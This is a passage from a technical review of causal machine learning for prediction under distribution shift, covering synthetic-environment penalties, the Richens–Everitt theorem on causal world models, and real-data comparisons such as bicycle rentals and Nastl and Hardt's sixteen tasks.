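Protection against other shifts depends on recovering the causal function. This requires the further assumption that no other model with constant error produces predictions correlated with ε. The assumption fails when all the variables are jointly normal, because the errors of ordinary regression are then independent of the features. Ordinary regression gets a penalty of zero, so the method returns it for every λ. A hidden common cause of the outcome and its direct causes is also a problem. In the salt example, stress is both the noise in Y and a cause of X, which violates even the basic model. The further assumption can't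 be tested with a single dataset. Yang and colleagues provide a test for constant error, but passing it doesn't show that a model is causal.

In their linear simulation, Y is 2 times its cause plus noise, and a second feature is an effect of Y. All models learned from 2,000 cases. The test environments then changed how the effect arises:

| Method | Mechanism unchanged | Sign reversed | More noise | Sign reversed, stronger effect |
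|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 2.86 | 9.17 | 8.93 | 13.86 |
| Synthetic environments, λ = 1,000,000 | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

The true causal function also has an error of about 4.01. This is an impressive result from a single dataset, but Yang and colleagues chose noise with two peaks, far from a normal distribution. In their harder, nonlinear simulation, the estimated function was closest to the causal one at λ values of 100 and 500, and at 10,000 it was further away than ordinary regression. Under the strongest reversal, the method cut the error from 5.01 to 2.30 at best, while the causal function's error was about 1. The developer would also have to choose λ without seeing these test environments.

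A developer with several real environments can compute the penalty within each one and add it to the DRIG objective. For linear models, the combined objective is an upper bound on both the worst-case risk for DRIG's shifts and the penalised risk for the synthetic ones.

### When robustness requires a causal model

These methods protect against limited families of shifts without learning a causal graph. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that this is impossible for a sufficiently large family. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and receives a utility. For a prediction model, the decision is the prediction, and the utility is the loss with its sign reversed. The regret of a decision rule is how far its average utility falls short of the best rule's in the same environment. The premises are:

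1. A causal graph over variables with finitely many values generates the environment. The graph includes all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.
2. The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. Most prediction tasks satisfy this, but a robot that changes its surroundings does not.
3. The best rule isn't the same under every distribution, so the agent has to adapt.
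4. The family of shifts contains every local intervention and every mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for example by setting it to 1 or reversing it. A mixture applies different interventions with chosen probabilities.
5. For each of these shifts, the agent has a decision rule with regret of at most δ.
6. The probabilities in the environment aren't one of a few finely tuned exceptions. One exception is a variable that affects only the spread of another when the agent's utility depends only on the average.

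Someone who knows the utility function and the agent's rule for each shift can therefore work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that affect the utility. The result is exact if δ = 0. If δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the reconstructed graph may omit weak arrows.

The proof relies on finding mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. The earlier two-variable example, where X equals Y in 80% of cases and the values of Y are equally common, shows why this works. Suppose an agent has to predict Y without seeing X, and an intervention sets X to 1 with probability p and otherwise sets Y to 0. If X causes Y, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.8p, so an optimal agent starts to predict Y = 1 when p passes 0.625. If Y causes X, setting X has no effect on Y, so the probability is 0.5p and the agent never has a reason to switch.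 An observer can therefore infer the direction of the arrow and the size of the effect from whether the agent switches and at what p.

If the agent in the first case is allowed a regret of 0.1, it could switch anywhere between 0.56 and 0.69. An observer would then place P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) between 0.73 and 0.89, which is less precise but still enough to show that X affects Y. Richens and Everitt also reconstructed graphs from agents' decisions in 1,000 simulated environments and compared the accuracy of the reconstructions at different levels of regret.

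No training method can adapt well to very rich families of shifts without causal knowledge. In particular, an algorithm that adapts well to both covariate shift and label shift must identify whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. If the training data and the algorithm's other assumptions don't determine the causal direction, no amount of computing power can guarantee that it adapts well to both shifts.

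The theorem doesn't imply that the designer must supply the graph, because an agent could learn the causal relationships from varied environments or experiments. The agent's causal model may also be implicit in its decisions instead of stored as a diagram.

It also concerns regret under shifts that the agent can respond to, whereas most of the methods above train one fixed model to keep its highest loss low. A model can meet one of these goals without meeting the other. In the two-variable example, predicting Y by coin toss gives an error of 0.5 in every environment and requires no causal knowledge. But its regret is 0.5 in an environment where Y is always 1, so it doesn't satisfy the fifth premise.

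The theorem also does not apply to small families of shifts. In the example where salt and climate shift together, the causal effect of salt is 1, but a coefficient of 2 on salt gives the lowest worst-case error when shifts in that one direction have no limit.

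## Whether causal structure has improved predictions on real data

Most comparisons so far have used simulated data, where researchers know the causal graph. On real data, they have to draw a graph, learn one, or judge which features are causes, and a model based on that graph or judgment may do worse than one that ignores causal structure.

### Bicycle rentals with a hand-drawn graph

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the surgery estimator on a public data set of bicycle rentals, which covers 17,379 hours over two years and records the temperature, the "feeling" temperature, the humidity and the wind speed in each hour. They drew a graph by hand, included hidden common causes for unrecorded factors that vary over time, and marked temperature, humidity and wind speed as mutable. No subset of features is stable in this graph, but a surgery estimator exists. It fits a regression on all four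 features, then averages the predictions over the temperatures that usually go with the hour's humidity and wind speed.

In each year, they held out one season and trained on the other three. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting the square root of the number of rentals. The "stable subset" column shows results for the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which tests subsets of features for stability.

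| Held-out season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Stable subset | Surgery estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
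| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of the eight seasons but clearly lost in seasons 1 and 3 of the second year. Its average error over the eight seasons was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression. Its highest error in any season was 54.8, the highest of the four methods, which is a poor result for a method meant to protect against bad environments. Subbaswamy and colleagues observe that it tended to beat ordinary regression in seasons where ordinary regression did badly. This is true of three of the four seasons they name, but not of the fourth, which was the hardest season for every method.

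### A stable subset on the same data

Subbaswamy and colleagues used these data again in their paper on the hierarchy of stable distributions, this time training random forests on one season and testing them on the other three. One model used all four features, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, the subset that passed the stability test.

| Mean squared error | Humidity and wind speed | All features |
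|---|---|---|
| Median in the training season | 41 | 37 |
| Average in the other seasons | 58 | 51 |
| Range in the other seasons | 35 | 105 |

A squared error can't be negative, so a range of 105 means that the highest error with all features was at least 105. The stable model's errors averaged 58, so its lowest error was at most 58 and, with a range of 35, its highest was at most 93. The stable model therefore had a lower worst-case error despite its higher average error, as the theory of the trade-off predicts.

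However, the researchers used held-out data from all four seasons to choose the subset, so the test seasons weren't really new. A developer with data from one season couldn't have made the same choice. The result also conflicts with the hand-drawn graph, which implies that no stable subset exists. Either the graph is wrong or the test accepted an unstable subset, as it often did in the simulation of the aspirin example.

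### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran a much larger test. They took 16 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a person has diabetes or voted in a presidential election. Each data set contains several environments, such as regions or types of insurance, and they kept some of the data's environments for testing. They sorted the features using published research, official sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

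- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those with a plausible but uncertain effect and those that the outcome may affect in turn.
- **Anti-causal:** the outcome almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.
- **Other:** everything else.

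For diabetes, only four of the 25 features counted as causal: education, sex, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Body mass index counted only as arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also change a person's weight. High blood pressure counted as anti-causal.

In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the best accuracy in the new environment, within the margins of error. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal models, except in one task where the causal model simply predicted the more common outcome. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment.

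Reddy and colleagues compared the same groups of features on eight of the tasks. These are the average accuracies for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees:

| Features | Training environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Almost all the improvement comes from the arguably causal features. With three of the four other training methods, these features did better in new environments than the full set, by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. The evidence is strong against using only the most certain causes, but much weaker against leaving out features that probably aren't causes. The short lists also contained little information. In seven of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome, so their accuracy is not evidence of whether a causal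 relationship is stable.

### What discovery algorithms selected

Nastl and Hardt also let algorithms choose the causes. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for features whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every training environment, found causes in one of six tasks. PC found causes in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one of 14. PC and FCI selected high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt consider it a consequence. On a sample of 1,000 people, another algorithm selected being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. The features that PC, FCI and invariant causal prediction selected never did better than the arguably causal ones. To run PC and FCI, Nastl and Hardt had to sort continuous variables into five categories, which may have hidden some real relationships.

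*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) uses simulations to compare models that use all features with models that use only the outcome's Markov boundary (its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects). Models given the true boundary often predicted much better than models with all features, especially when there were many features and few of them mattered. But models given a boundary learned by causal discovery rarely beat those with all features, and the discovery algorithms could not finish in the available computing time on the problems where the true boundary would have helped most.

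*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reports a more encouraging result on six of the real data sets. As its models grew, a method that looks for invariant rules tended to keep finding features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, while a similar method that doesn't require invariance sometimes stopped finding them. The first method looked for invariance across both the original training environments and the held-out ones, so this wasn't a test of prediction in a new environment.

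### Mild shifts

One explanation for Nastl and Hardt's result is that the environments didn't differ enough for using only causal features to help. In a reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examine the three tasks where using only causal features had hurt predictions most. The relationship between the outcome and many of the non-causal features had barely changed between environments, so there was little reason to leave those features out.

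They also simulate data from this equation, where x is the causal feature, r contains the other features and s is 1 in training:

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise

When s stays at 1, the model with all features wins, and when s changes to −1, the model with only x wins. The turning point is easy to find if all the features are independent with mean 0 and the noise has variance 1. If B is the variance of bᵀr, the expected squared errors are

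all features: 1 + (1 − s)²B

x only: 1 + s²B

The model with all features is better as long as s is above ½, so leaving out the other features helps only if their contribution loses more than half its strength. But r directly affects y in this equation, so the simulated change is a change in the outcome's own mechanism.

In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave better predictions only when the shift was strong and affected nothing but the anti-causal features. Their real shifts did some harm, since XGBoost lost about eight percentage points in new environments in the comparison by Reddy and colleagues. But that loss doesn't show that the non-causal relationships weakened a lot or reversed, which is what matters here, because a change in how common the outcome is can also reduce accuracy. Most of these relationships probably didn't change that much, since the non-causal features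 usually didn't hurt predictions. The results support this explanation, but they can't show that causal features would give better predictions under stronger shifts.

Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases where causal structure might improve predictions. In data on pneumonia patients from 78 hospitals, those with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern could recommend treating these high-risk patients at home. In the second case, models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its information system in 2008. They remained fairly accurate if experts had first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts. Nastl and Hardt say the second case supports causal modelling only if those concepts reflect causal relationships.

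### Wrong labels

Machlanski and colleagues note that many features labelled causal, such as place of birth in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relationship with the outcome. They conclude that the labels were wrong or there were hidden common causes. This doesn't quite follow, because the theory implies a stable relationship only given all the direct causes together. The relationship between one cause and the outcome can change just because another cause becomes more common.

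The feature definitions are better evidence of a mistake. One task is to predict whether a student solves a problem on the first attempt, and Nastl and Hardt labelled the number of attempts a cause. A student who succeeds the first time has no reason to try again, so the number of attempts is more likely an effect.

Nastl and Hardt expected some mistakes in which features they had labelled causal, and tested whether these mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. No random subset clearly outperformed the full set of features, except in the task about students. In that task, every subset that did so left out the skill that the problem tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

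How much this rules out depends on the number of features. The task on lead exposure in children has seven features, so it has only 128 subsets. Five hundred random draws would cover nearly all of them, so different labels almost certainly couldn't have reversed the result. The income task has 23 features and about 8.4 million subsets, so the right subset could easily have been missing from the sample. Causal discovery can't settle the question either, because PC can return a wrong graph that agrees with every test it ran, as Faltenbacher and colleagues showed.

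### Unrecorded causes

Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden common causes that differ between environments. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions by carrying information about the hidden cause, as it did in their simulations. A follow-up paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), gives the same explanation for shifts in real tabular data and studies why boosting methods such as XGBoost handle them better than methods designed for new environments.

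Reddy and colleagues report, as evidence from real data, that P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) all differed between environments in all eight tasks. But these differences can occur without a hidden common cause. In the laboratory example, all four distributions would differ at a second hospital with more sick patients and a different testing policy.

Their figures also have a problem. They measure each change by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For features X, outcome Y and environment E, the four quantities must satisfy

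I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y)

In seven of the eight tasks, the reported values of I(Y; E | X), which measures the change in P(Y | X), are between 1.9 and 2.1, but mutual information with a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 1 bit. If the other three figures are right, the formula gives values between 0.02 and 0.10 for five tasks, 0.24 for high blood pressure, 0.25 for the task about students and 0.42 for public health insurance. So P(Y | X) may have changed much less than reported in most of the tasks.

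The way the tasks define their environments is stronger evidence of missing causes. In the blood pressure task, the test environment is people who are overweight or obese. Nastl and Hardt list obesity as a risk factor for high blood pressure, but body mass index isn't among the features. The causal model therefore lacks a cause that differs by design between training and testing, so no theorem guarantees that the model will be stable. This confirms the explanation for at least one task, but doesn't show how much of the overall result missing causes account for. The model with all features also lacks body mass index, and it still did at least as well as the causal model.

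### Averages and worst cases

Nastl and Hardt report one accuracy figure for new environments in each task. They tested income predictions only on New England and voting predictions only on the South. The theory concerns the highest error across all environments in the uncertainty set, which could occur in one they didn't test. Even if causal features did better in one new environment out of ten, there would be about a 19% chance that they did better in none of 16 independent tests. The real tests aren't fully independent, since four of the tasks use the same census survey.

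The bicycle studies tested several new environments for the same task, but their results conflict. Using only humidity and wind speed worsened average performance but improved the worst case, while the surgery estimator did worse than ordinary regression on both. The gene experiments by Kostin and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggest that the ranking of methods also depends on whether new environments shift in directions seen in training. Nastl and Hardt's regional data would allow a more direct test, in which researchers could train on a few regions, test on each of the others separately, and compare the highest error for each group of features.
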